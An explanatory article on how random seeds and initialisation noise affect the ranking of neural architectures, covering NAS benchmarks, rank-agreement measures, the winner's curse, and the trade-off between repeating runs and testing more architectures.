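# Random seeds, lucky initialisations and the ranking of neural architectures

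## How architectures are ranked and what a random seed changes

A neural network's architecture is the set of layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Researchers usually compare two architectures by training one network of each on the same data and comparing their scores. The scores also depend on random choices made in training. The best-known of these is the initialisation, the random values given to a network's weights before training starts. A whole number called the seed determines these values, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same values.

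In *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026), the ranking of two language models depended on the random seed. The models have about 123 million weights each and differ only in whether the vector that passes from layer to layer is treated as three equal stripes (N=3) or as one (N=1). The paper compares them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With seed 42, the N=3 model scored better and was ahead at all 30 checkpoints, so the training curves gave no sign that its lead was luck. Abu Ayyash then trained both models with two more seeds, and the N=1 model scored better each time.

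| Seed | Perplexity, N=3 | Perplexity, N=1 | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | N=3 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | N=1 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | N=1 |

N=1 is ahead by 0.08 on average, with a standard error of 0.09. Three seeds are too few to tell whether either design is better.

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, found that changing only the seed could shift the F1 scores of two systems for recognising names in text by a percentage point. F1 is a standard accuracy measure for that task, and the shift was enough to make the same system look either state-of-the-art or mediocre.

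### Weights, training and the three sets of data

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture determines the operations and their order, and the weights are numbers used in them. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave completely differently.

The weights can't all start at zero, because neurons in a layer that start out identical get identical corrections during training and stay identical. So programmers draw the starting weights at random. A common rule draws them from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The rule is part of the training recipe, and the seed determines which weights are drawn.

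Training then works by gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, measures the network's error on them (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times; one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Many settings of the weights give a low loss, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the batches used along the way. From here on, a run means one training of one architecture with one seed.

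Researchers split their data into three sets to get an unbiased score. They use the training set to update the weights, the validation set to choose between trained networks, and the test set to evaluate the chosen network. For example, *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) divides CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. Its rule is that test accuracy must never guide the search for an architecture. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, so the winner's score on the images used to choose it is probably too high.

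### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A seed can fix the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the augmentation, meaning the random flips and crops applied to images so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, and a seed can fix that selection too. One seed may control all of these, or each may have its own.

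Two runs with the same seed can still diverge because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. These small differences can grow during training. The programmer can prevent this by forcing the hardware to use a fixed order, but that usually makes it slower.

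Studies of "the effect of the seed" differ in which of these they vary. In a smaller version of the experiment above, with 5.5 million weights, Abu Ayyash changed only the initial weights and kept the data seed at 42. Perplexity over five runs ranged from 13.79 to 13.90. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) measures the combined effect of everything that depends on the seed in image classifiers, on the grounds that if the total is small, each part must be negligible. The runs in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) are also identical except for the seed, and some pairs differ by more than one percentage point in test accuracy.

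A combined figure like that is fine for judging how far to trust a single score, but much less useful for finding out where the luck comes from. The lottery-ticket hypothesis, for instance, holds that a network contains a small subnetwork whose initial weights happen to suit it for training. A spread that might have come from the data order is weak evidence for or against that hypothesis.

### Neural architecture search

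Comparing two designs by hand is the simple case. In neural architecture search, a program proposes architectures, scores them and returns the best one it found. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, follow the usual division of such a system into three parts:

- The search space is the set of architectures that the program may propose. Most search spaces keep the overall skeleton of the network fixed and vary a small building block, the cell, which the skeleton repeats many times.
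- The search strategy decides which architecture to try next. It can be as simple as random sampling, or it can mutate the best designs so far, or learn from earlier scores.
- The scoring method estimates how good a candidate is. Full training is the most reliable and the most expensive. Cheaper methods train for fewer epochs, or let many candidates share one set of weights.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*, write the whole problem as two nested minimisations. In slightly simplified notation, with L for the loss, a for an architecture and w for its weights:

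```
choose a to minimise   L(a, w*(a), validation data)
where w*(a) is the w that minimises   L(a, w, training data)
```

In the inner line, w*(a) denotes a single set of trained weights for each architecture. In practice, each seed produces different weights with a different validation loss, so the comparison in the outer line depends on the seed used to train each architecture.

After the search, researchers normally train the winning architecture again from scratch, often for longer or in a larger version, and report that network's test score. Luck can therefore enter in at least two places, because the search seed affects which architecture is chosen and the final training seed affects how well that architecture scores. In their own comparison of search methods, Yang and colleagues ran each method with eight search seeds and used the same seed for all the final trainings.

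Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reviewed recent papers from the main conferences and found that all but two reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run of the search. None of the papers with public code had released their seeds, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends repeating the entire search with several seeds where the budget allows. It reports that reproducing a published result sometimes took several runs of the original code, which suggests that the published run was a lucky one.

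### Tables of finished runs

Repeating searches and training runs with different seeds takes a lot of compute, so much of the evidence about seeds comes from tabular benchmarks. A tabular benchmark is a search space in which somebody has already trained every architecture and stored the results. A researcher can then simulate a search in seconds by looking up scores instead of training networks.

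NAS-Bench-101 was the first. Its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each inner node performs one of three operations, which gives about 423,000 distinct architectures. Ying and colleagues trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times from different random initialisations, at each of four training lengths from 4 to 108 epochs. This produced over five million trained networks and took more than 100 years of computing time on a single TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. When a simulated search looks up an architecture's score, the recommended procedure is to return the score from one of the three runs at random, so that luck affects the search as it would a real one.

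Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table that covers more datasets. Each cell has four nodes and six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including "nothing". That makes 5^6 = 15,625 architectures, with results on three image datasets. Many of these architectures are equivalent, and Mehta, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite*, put the number of distinct ones at 6,466. The table holds up to three runs per architecture, with the seeds 777, 888 and 999, and *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters* (2024) reports that the three seeds produce slightly different rankings.

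NAS-Bench-101 trained every architecture in its search space three times, but three runs are too few to make clear which one is best. The highest mean test accuracy is 94.32%, and eleven other architectures lie within two standard errors of it.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are the two usual measures of agreement between rankings, and either can show how much a ranking changes between seeds. Both are 1 when the two rankings are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

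Suppose five architectures are each trained twice, with these (invented) accuracies:

| Architecture | Seed 1 | Rank | Seed 2 | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94.3% | 1 | 93.9% | 3 |
| B | 94.1% | 2 | 94.2% | 1 |
| C | 93.9% | 3 | 94.0% | 2 |
| D | 93.6% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |
| E | 93.1% | 5 | 93.4% | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Five architectures make ten pairs. Three pairs (A and B, A and C, D and E) change order between the seeds, and the other seven keep it. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that change, divided by the total, which gives (7 - 3)/10 = 0.4.

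Spearman's rho is based on how far each architecture moves in the ranking. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. With n architectures and no ties, rho is 1 - 6 × (sum of squares)/(n × (n² - 1)), which here is 1 - 48/120 = 0.6. Tau and rho give different values for the same data, so a tau from one paper isn't directly comparable with a rho from another.

Tau is easier to interpret. Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is (1 - tau)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means that 30% of pairs flip. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures from a popular search space with two seeds each, tau was 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs swapped places. Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps, so swapping two architectures that are 0.01 points apart affects it as much as swapping two that are a whole point apart, provided the ranks are the same.

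### Expected score and seed noise

The rest of the argument needs a little notation. Write a for an architecture and s for a seed. Then

```
score(a, s) = μ(a) + ε(a, s)
```

Here μ(a) is the expected score, the average that architecture a would reach over all seeds with the training recipe fixed. The noise ε(a, s) is the difference between the score from seed s and μ(a), and it averages to zero over seeds. Its typical size is the between-seed standard deviation, σ. Any score can be split this way, but it is a further assumption that the noise follows a normal distribution or that σ is the same for every architecture.

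The noise depends on the architecture a as well as the seed s. In the example at the start, seed 42 gave the best of the three results for N=3 and the worst for N=1. Three seeds are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that 42 is a "good seed" in general, or that the luck cancels when both architectures get the same seed.

The chance of ranking two architectures correctly depends on the gap between their expected scores relative to σ. If each architecture is run once and the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally large for both, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. When the true gap is half of σ, the runs come out in the wrong order about 36% of the time. This falls to about 24% for a gap of σ, 8% for 2σ and 2% for 3σ.

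Whether the seed matters depends largely on which architectures are being compared. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes 500 image classifiers from a broad search space, where the middle half of the error rates on CIFAR-10 ran from 11.5% to 15.5%. Two of these architectures were trained 250 times each, and their error rates had essentially no overlap, so a single run of each would almost always have ranked them correctly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity: a better architecture brought over 13 times the median gain from picking the best seed. In contrast, Yang and colleagues trained 214 architectures from the search space of DARTS, a widely used search method, and all of their accuracies fell between 96.18% and 97.56%. A range that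 narrow leaves little room for differences that are large relative to the noise.

*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a search that could evaluate every architecture in NAS-Bench-101. The search selected the architecture with the highest validation accuracy in a single run, which is μ plus noise. The paper used mean test accuracy over all three runs, an estimate of μ, as "ground truth". In one such selection the chosen architecture had a mean test accuracy of 94.08%, and the average over 100 repetitions with different stored runs was 94.18%, below the highest mean in the table, 94.32%. Seed noise explains only part of the gap, because the validation and test images also differ. The 94.32% probably contains some luck too, because it is the highest of some 423,000 three-run averages.

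### Two meanings of "average over initialisations"

The phrase "average performance over random initialisations" can mean two different things. Usually it means the average final score after training the network from each of many random initialisations. This average estimates μ(a), provided the rest of the recipe, including its other random choices, is the same as in the runs of interest. Computing it requires a full training run for every initialisation.

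It can also mean the average before any training. In that case one draws many sets of random weights, computes some number from each untrained network, and averages those numbers. This takes far less compute because nothing is trained. But it estimates a different quantity from μ(a), and only experiments can show whether it ranks architectures in a similar order.

Accuracy averaged over random seeds can't be used to rank untrained architectures. In an ordinary classifier with ten equally common classes, the ten output neurons all get their starting weights from the same distribution, so before training each class is equally likely to get the highest score for any given image. The expected accuracy is therefore 10% for every such architecture, good or bad. A method that ranks untrained networks has to measure something else, such as how differently they respond to different images.

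## The case for averaging over seeds

The best evidence that one run per architecture can mislead comes from the DARTS search space. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from that space, which averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. They trained 32 architectures with two seeds each, and accuracy differed between the seeds by 0.13 points on average and 0.39 at most. A gain of 0.39 points would lift an average architecture into roughly the top 5%, which helps explain why the rankings from the two seeds agreed only moderately (the tau of 0.48 mentioned earlier).

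The gains from search methods in such spaces are also small. Yang and colleagues ran eight methods on CIFAR-10 and compared each with random architectures from its own search space. Six of the eight either beat the random architectures by less than 0.5% in relative terms or did worse.

Yang and colleagues also looked into why the DARTS range is so narrow. All the available operations may be good, so that it hardly matters which the search picks. To test this, they built a deliberately poor set of operations, with plain convolutions (filters that slide over the image) as large as 11×11 pixels in place of more efficient ones. The accuracies of 56 random architectures built from this set were only about 0.18 points lower. They concluded that most of the performance comes from the hand-designed structure around the operations, which the search never changes.

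Yang and colleagues' experiment on depth is harder to interpret. Many methods search with a small network of 8 cells and then build the winner with 20. They trained another 32 architectures at both depths with the same seed. The rankings at the two depths had a tau of 0.54, and some architectures moved 18 places. They took this as a sign that depth changes which architecture is best, and suggested that lucky initial weights of the lottery-ticket kind might contribute. But changing only the seed gave a tau of 0.48, so seed noise could account for the whole effect. Using the same seed at both depths doesn't remove that noise, because a 20-cell network has more weights than an 8-cell one and can't start from the same values. Separating the two effects would take several runs per architecture at each depth.

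### The chance of a wrong order

It is easy to work out how much averaging helps when there are only two architectures. Suppose A's expected score is higher than B's by some gap, and each gets n runs with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is σ√(2/n). The order comes out wrong when this difference falls below zero:

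```
P(wrong order) = Φ( -gap / (σ × √(2/n)) )
```

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the result for σ = 0.2 points.

| Runs per architecture | Wrong order, gap of 0.1 | Wrong order, gap of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% |
| 10 | 13% | 1% |
| 25 | 4% | 0.02% |

Three runs per architecture, the number in NAS-Bench-101, still leave a more than one in four chance of ranking two architectures in the wrong order when the gap between them is half of σ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 5.4 × (σ/gap)² runs per architecture. If σ is 0.2, that is 22 runs for a gap of 0.1 and 87 for a gap of 0.05.

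A σ of 0.2 is realistic for CIFAR-10. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports a standard deviation of 0.20 points over 500 seeds of one small network. In the DARTS space, σ seems to be a bit lower. Yang and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.13 points between two runs, which implies a σ of about 0.12, because two independent runs differ by 1.13σ on average. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports 0.16 for 500 architectures from that space with five seeds each, and notes that ranking them correctly from a single run is still difficult. Even with a σ of 0.12, single runs would put two architectures whose mean accuracies differ by 0.1 points in the wrong order 28% of the time.

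*Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2022) tests averaging on real networks that outline the prostate in medical scans. The networks are scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the outlined region overlaps with an expert's. Two of the networks were about 0.01 apart in a separate evaluation. In 30 comparisons using one run of each, the better network won 17 times, hardly better than a coin toss. It won 21 out of 30 when the scores were averages of five runs, and 29 out of 30 when they were averages of 15. The paper also compares averaging with single runs at equal compute.

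That improvement is somewhat faster than the formula predicts. With only 30 comparisons per setting, this could be chance. It could also result from the design, because the runs used different validation scans as well as different seeds. Each group of five runs used every scan for validation exactly once, which cancels some noise that independent runs would leave in.

### When a single run is enough

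The argument so far applies to architectures with similar scores. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers of quite different designs 50 times on each of three datasets. The between-seed standard deviation was between 0.13 and 0.69 points, but the gaps between architectures on the same dataset were between 1.0 and 12.3 points. By the formula, comparing one run of each would give the wrong order less than once in a thousand tries, even for the pair whose gap is smallest relative to its noise.

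Huang mainly wanted to get more precision from the same runs. A run's validation loss a third of the way through training gives some hint of whether the run is lucky, so it can be used to correct for that luck. With 50 runs per architecture, this correction narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, though never by more than 9%. With ten runs, it widened all nine intervals, because ten runs are too few to estimate the correction well. It therefore doesn't help much when people most want to save on runs.

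The formula also assumes that the two architectures' noise is independent, which is sometimes false. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs for robot-control models, using the same five seeds for both.

| Success rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EffVLA | 79.8% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| OFT | 79.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
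| Difference | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

Across seeds, the two architectures' scores have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points, and EffVLA leads by 1.1 points on average. If the noise were independent, comparing single runs would give the wrong order about 28% of the time. But seeds that are bad for one design are also bad for the other (the correlation is 0.98), and EffVLA scores higher on every seed. If both architectures have standard deviation σ over n shared seeds and their scores have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average difference is σ√(2(1 - ρ)/n). A high correlation makes this small, so it makes sense to use the same seeds for both architectures and compare them seed by seed. This requires no extra runs, but it doesn't reliably reduce the noise. In Abu Ayyash's language models, seed 42 was the best of three for one design and the worst for the other.

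Other results are also mixed. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), all 12 leading architectures kept their lead across three seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 34 metrics to compare variants of the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. On nine metrics the same variant won with all three seeds, and on another nine a different variant won with each seed.

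### Ranking many architectures

A search has to rank many architectures, with gaps of all sizes. Let V be the variance of their expected scores, so that single-run scores have a variance of V + σ². Two sets of single-run scores with different seeds share only the V part, and the correlation between them is

```
r = V / (V + σ²)
```

Averaging over n runs replaces σ² with σ²/n. Substituting this and rearranging gives the correlation between two independent sets of n-run averages:

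```
r_n = n × r / (1 + (n - 1) × r)
```

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions to it.

Applying it to the DARTS space requires converting tau to a correlation. If the scores are normally distributed, r = sin(π × tau/2), so a tau of 0.48 corresponds to an r of about 0.68. This means that roughly two thirds of the variance in single-run scores comes from real differences between architectures and one third from luck. The correlation between n-run averages and the expected scores is the square root of r_n. Converting these correlations back to tau gives the following predictions.

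| Runs per architecture | Tau between two independent rankings | Tau with the ranking by expected score | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 7% |

The tau of 0.48 compares two noisy rankings with each other, so a single-run ranking is closer than that to the true ranking. The first few extra runs help the most. However, these conclusions rest on one measurement with 32 architectures, and a tau from so few has a standard error of about 0.1.

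The order at the top of the ranking matters most in a search, and noise makes that part of the ranking less reliable than the rest. The best architectures are closer together in performance than architectures in general, so V is smaller among them, while σ may be about the same. Dushatskiy and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation between two seeds was below 0.1 among the top 20% of their prostate networks.

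Dong and colleagues ranked the top 20% of architectures in NATS-Bench twice, once by the average of all available runs and once by a single run picked at random for each architecture. Tau between the two rankings was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on ImageNet-16-120, a set of shrunken photographs in 120 classes. These values overstate how well two runs agree, because the single run is also part of the average. If every architecture had three runs and the scores were roughly normal, tau between two independent single runs would be only about 0.60, 0.49 and 0.60.

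### The winner's curse

Noise also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a search runs 100 architectures once each, and all have the same expected score. One still comes first, by luck. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so with σ at 0.2 points the winner's score is about half a point too high. That is more than most of the gains that search methods achieved over random choice on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Averaging over n runs divides the error by √n, so ten runs per architecture would reduce it to 0.16 points.

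*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports training the same network with 10,000 seeds. This resembles an architecture search in which all the candidates are equally good. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, and the luckiest seed reached 90.83%. The paper suggests that something similar happens across a research field. The major computer vision conferences get more than 10,000 submissions a year, most of them after a lot of trial and error. Reviewers prefer high scores, so the published results probably include disproportionately many lucky runs.

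In a real search the architectures do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case and credits the idea to earlier work on the "optimizer's curse", including a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. In the notation used here,

```
average overstatement = (1 - r) × s × κ
```

where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (2.5 for 100 candidates). With r = 0.68 and s = 0.23, as in the DARTS space, the best of 100 architectures looks about 0.18 points better than it is. By the same reasoning, the best of Yang and colleagues' 214 architectures, which scored 97.56%, probably has an expected score of around 97.4%.

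The bias gets worse when researchers keep a new design only if it beats the old one. The same paper gives an example in which a change worsens performance by e and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53e on average, so the change appears to improve performance by about half of e.

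The 2.5σ figure is an upper limit for a search over 100 architectures, and the bias in practice may be far smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured a related bias in automated machine learning on 58 datasets. It tested how much test accuracy appears to rise when the candidate is picked by test score instead of validation score. The rise was 0.11 points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80. A theoretical bound for 80 equally good candidates was 1.30 points. The two figures for 80 candidates aren't quite comparable, because the bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while the experiment compares it with one already selected for its validation score.

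Retraining the winner with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its expected score, but it can't recover a better architecture that the search rejected because of an unlucky run.

### Repeating the whole search

To see how much the search seed matters, Li and Talwalkar ran one search method six times on CIFAR-10. The method trains one set of weights that all candidate architectures share, uses it to score thousands of random candidates, and trains the most promising ones from scratch. They then trained each of the six winners with ten seeds. The winners' average test errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. The standard error of most of these averages is only about 0.03 percentage points, so some searches probably found better architectures than others.

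Li and Talwalkar ran the method twice on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and got final perplexities of 55.5 and 56.5. The first result was better than the published results of two leading methods, DARTS (55.7) and ENAS (56.3), while the second was worse than both.

Li and Talwalkar also tested a simpler baseline on CIFAR-10, random search that stops unpromising runs early. The architecture it selected had an average error of 3.03% over ten seeds, but the best seed reached 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. If they had reported only their best run, random search would have appeared to beat ENAS.

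Repeat searches still vary a great deal in recent work, particularly when the search space is large. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to build sequence models from basic operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. They ran three searches of 1,000 candidates each per difficulty level, on six small test tasks. The best models from the three searches averaged 83.9%, 65.9% and 65.5% accuracy at the normal level, and 58.2%, 54.7% and 42.0% at the hard level. Mamba, an established architecture, got 84.2% on the normal tasks, so anyone who saw only the first search would conclude that the method nearly matches Mamba.

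Woehrle and colleagues attribute the variation to the enormous search space and a fairly crude search algorithm. They trained each winner three times on every task, and scores mostly differed much less between runs of the same winner than between winners. On one memory task, for example, the three winners from the normal level scored 99.8%, 4.2% and 35.8%, and each varied by less than a point between runs. Training one winner more times would therefore have given a precise score for that architecture, but a poor idea of what the method usually finds.

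Ideally one would vary both the search seed and the final training seed, but that multiplies the compute required. *LESS* (2026) reports six searches in the DARTS space, three on each of two datasets, and trains all six winners with seed 123. It acknowledges that its reported spread therefore reflects variation from the search but not from the final training. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs, or the median and quartiles if the noise is lopsided. It also recommends a simple sequence of seeds, such as 1 to 10, which makes it harder to pick out lucky ones afterwards.

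### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging over seeds brings a score closer to μ(a), but μ(a) depends on the training recipe. If the recipe suits some architectures better than others, every run has the same bias, and adding seeds will not remove it.

For example, suppose B is 0.1 points better than A when each has its own best learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). The experiment uses the same learning rate for both, which lowers B's score by 0.3 points, so A's expected score is 0.2 higher. With σ at 0.2, B ranks first in 24% of comparisons between single runs but in only 1% of comparisons between ten-run averages, so averaging makes the wrong answer look more certain.

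Training recipes have large enough effects that they could change how architectures rank. Yang and colleagues trained eight random DARTS architectures with ten recipes, and accuracy rose by more than three points from the barest recipe to the one with every popular trick. The largest gain any search method achieved over random architectures on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. This doesn't show that recipes change the ranking, because a recipe could help every architecture equally.

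Training length may well change how architectures rank. Li and Talwalkar trained the winners of four DARTS searches, and the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600. On Penn Treebank, the winners of their two searches had validation perplexities of 63.8 and 63.9 after 300 epochs, but the final test perplexities after 3,600 epochs were the 55.5 and 56.5 given above. These are single runs, so noise may explain some of the differences. But if architectures learn at different speeds, more seeds at 300 epochs would only make the ranking at that length more exact, and it might not match the ranking after longer training.

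*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study on pneumonia in children, found that changing the evaluation protocol can have larger effects than changing the architecture. Combining the predictions of three seeds didn't alter that conclusion.

The most direct comparison between recipe and seed effects is in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*. The NAS-Bench-201 table uses one learning rate and one rule for drawing initial weights for all of its architectures. The paper derives settings that depend on how each network is wired. A layer that receives several inputs gets smaller initial weights, so that the sum of its inputs doesn't become too large. The learning rate for a convolutional network is proportional to

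```
1 / ( q × √(L₁³ + L₂³ + ... ) )
```

where q is the width of the convolution filters and each L is the number of activation steps along one path from input to output. Deeper and more branched networks therefore get smaller learning rates. A network with two paths, of lengths 1 and 3, should train at about a fifth of the rate of a network with a single path of length 1, because √(1 + 27) is about 5.3.

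The paper retrained a random sample of the NAS-Bench-201 architectures with these settings and otherwise kept the original recipe. Accuracy rose by 0.44 points on average on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on ImageNet-16-120. The gaps between architectures shrank, and the ranking changed most among the best ones.

To check that this wasn't seed noise, the paper compared rankings on CIFAR-100. The rankings from the table's three seeds agreed better with each other than the new ranking agreed with the table's three-seed average. This was true for the full set of architectures and for every top fraction the paper examined, down to the best 1%. An average of three runs is less noisy than a single run, so if the new settings had made no difference, the new ranking should have agreed with the average at least as well as two single seeds agree with each other. More seeds in the original table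 couldn't have revealed the problem, since every run would have used the same learning rate.

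## The case for testing more architectures instead of repeating runs

A search limited to 300 training runs can test 300 architectures once each, 100 of them three times, or 30 of them ten times. Each repeat makes one architecture's score more reliable, but it uses a run that could have gone to an untried architecture, which might have been better than any in the sample.

### One run each or several

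Which choice is better depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between architectures. Suppose a search draws M architectures at random, runs each one n times and returns the one with the highest average. If the expected scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, the winner's expected score exceeds that of an average architecture by

```
lead = κ(M) × V / √(V + σ²/n)
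```

V is again the variance of the expected scores, and κ(M) is the expected maximum of M standard normal draws, as in the formula for the winner's curse. More repeats shrink σ²/n, and more architectures raise κ. But κ grows slowly, from 2.04 for 30 architectures to 2.51 for 100 and 2.88 for 300.

The table shows the lead in accuracy points for a budget of 300 runs. Both columns use a standard deviation of 0.19 points for the expected scores. Yang and colleagues' measurements in the DARTS space imply this value and a σ of about 0.13.

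| Runs per architecture | Architectures tried | Lead if σ = 0.13 | Lead if σ = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Single runs do best with the smaller noise, although three runs per architecture do almost as well. With the larger noise, single runs do worst, and there is little difference between three, five and ten runs. At this budget, three runs per architecture do better than one when σ is more than about three quarters of the standard deviation of the expected scores. The estimated σ for the DARTS space is slightly below that threshold, but the estimate comes from only 32 architectures, so the true value could easily be above it.

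The case for trying more architectures is much stronger when the candidates differ a lot. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each of its probe architectures with 100 seeds. Picking the seed with the best validation loss instead of the median one lowered test loss by 0.008 on average across architectures, and by 0.003 for the median architecture. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best architecture, with the median seed for both, lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025, which is about five times the average gain from choosing a seed and 13 times the median gain. This comparison favours architecture choice because it sets the best design against a basic one. It also measures the gain from keeping the best run, not from averaging runs. Still, someone who had tried only linear probes would have gained far more from a second architecture than from another 99 seeds.

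There is also a mathematical theory of this trade-off. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies a learner with more options than it can ever try. Each option (here, an architecture) has an unknown average payoff, and each trial (a training run) returns a noisy sample of it. After n trials the learner must choose one option, and its loss is the gap between that option's average payoff and the best possible average.

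Carpentier and Valko show that the right strategy depends on how rare good options are. They assume that the share of options within ε of the best is roughly ε^β. Halving ε halves this share when β = 1 and cuts it to a sixteenth when β = 4, so near-best options are much rarer with the larger β.

Their algorithm tries each of a set of options once. It then repeatedly retries whichever option could still plausibly be the best, doubling that option's total number of trials each time, and finally selects the option it has tried most. The number of starting options grows in proportion to n^(β/2) if β is below 2, and almost in proportion to n if β is 2 or more. So with β = 1, a budget four times as large should cover only twice as many architectures, with the rest spent on repeats. When good architectures are rare, nearly all of the extra budget should go into new ones.

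Carpentier and Valko also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate of improvement, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The theory gives only growth rates, so it doesn't determine whether a search with 300 runs should try 50 architectures or 200. But even where it favours many repeats, they are spread unevenly, and most architectures get very few runs.

### Learning from many single runs

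Similar architectures tend to get similar scores, so a run of one is also evidence about the others, which the calculations so far have ignored. A model that predicts scores from designs can use this evidence. When it learns from single runs of many architectures, the effects of lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel, even though no architecture has been run twice.

Linear regression is the simplest example. Fitting a model with p adjustable numbers to N noisy scores leaves noise in the fitted scores with an average variance of σ² × p/N. With 500 architectures, each run once, and 50 adjustable numbers, that is σ²/10, the same as for an average of ten runs. Using the 500 runs to test each architecture ten times would give the same precision for only 50 architectures. However, this works only if the model can describe the expected scores. If an architecture is much better than its features suggest,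 the model will underestimate its score, and more single runs of other architectures won't necessarily correct that.

*Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* tested the idea on the 423,000 architectures of NAS-Bench-101, using a surrogate, a model that predicts an architecture's score without training the architecture. The surrogate was a graph neural network that takes a cell's nodes and connections as input. It learned from one of the three stored validation accuracies for each architecture and was tested on predicting the average of the other two. Its predictions were off by 0.34 points on average, while the single run it had learned from was off by 0.45. Its ranking was also closer to the ranking by the other two runs, with a tau of 0.87 against 0.83.

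These figures understate the advantage, because the average of two runs is noisy and even a perfect prediction would not match it exactly. The paper's mean squared errors (0.0000302 for the surrogate and 0.0000544 for the single run) let us subtract that noise. If the runs are independent, the surrogate's prediction was about as accurate as an average of three runs.

However, the surrogate beat the single run only when it was trained on more than about 21,500 architectures. That is only 5% of the table, so most of the predictions were for architectures outside its training data, but few searches can include 21,500 training runs.

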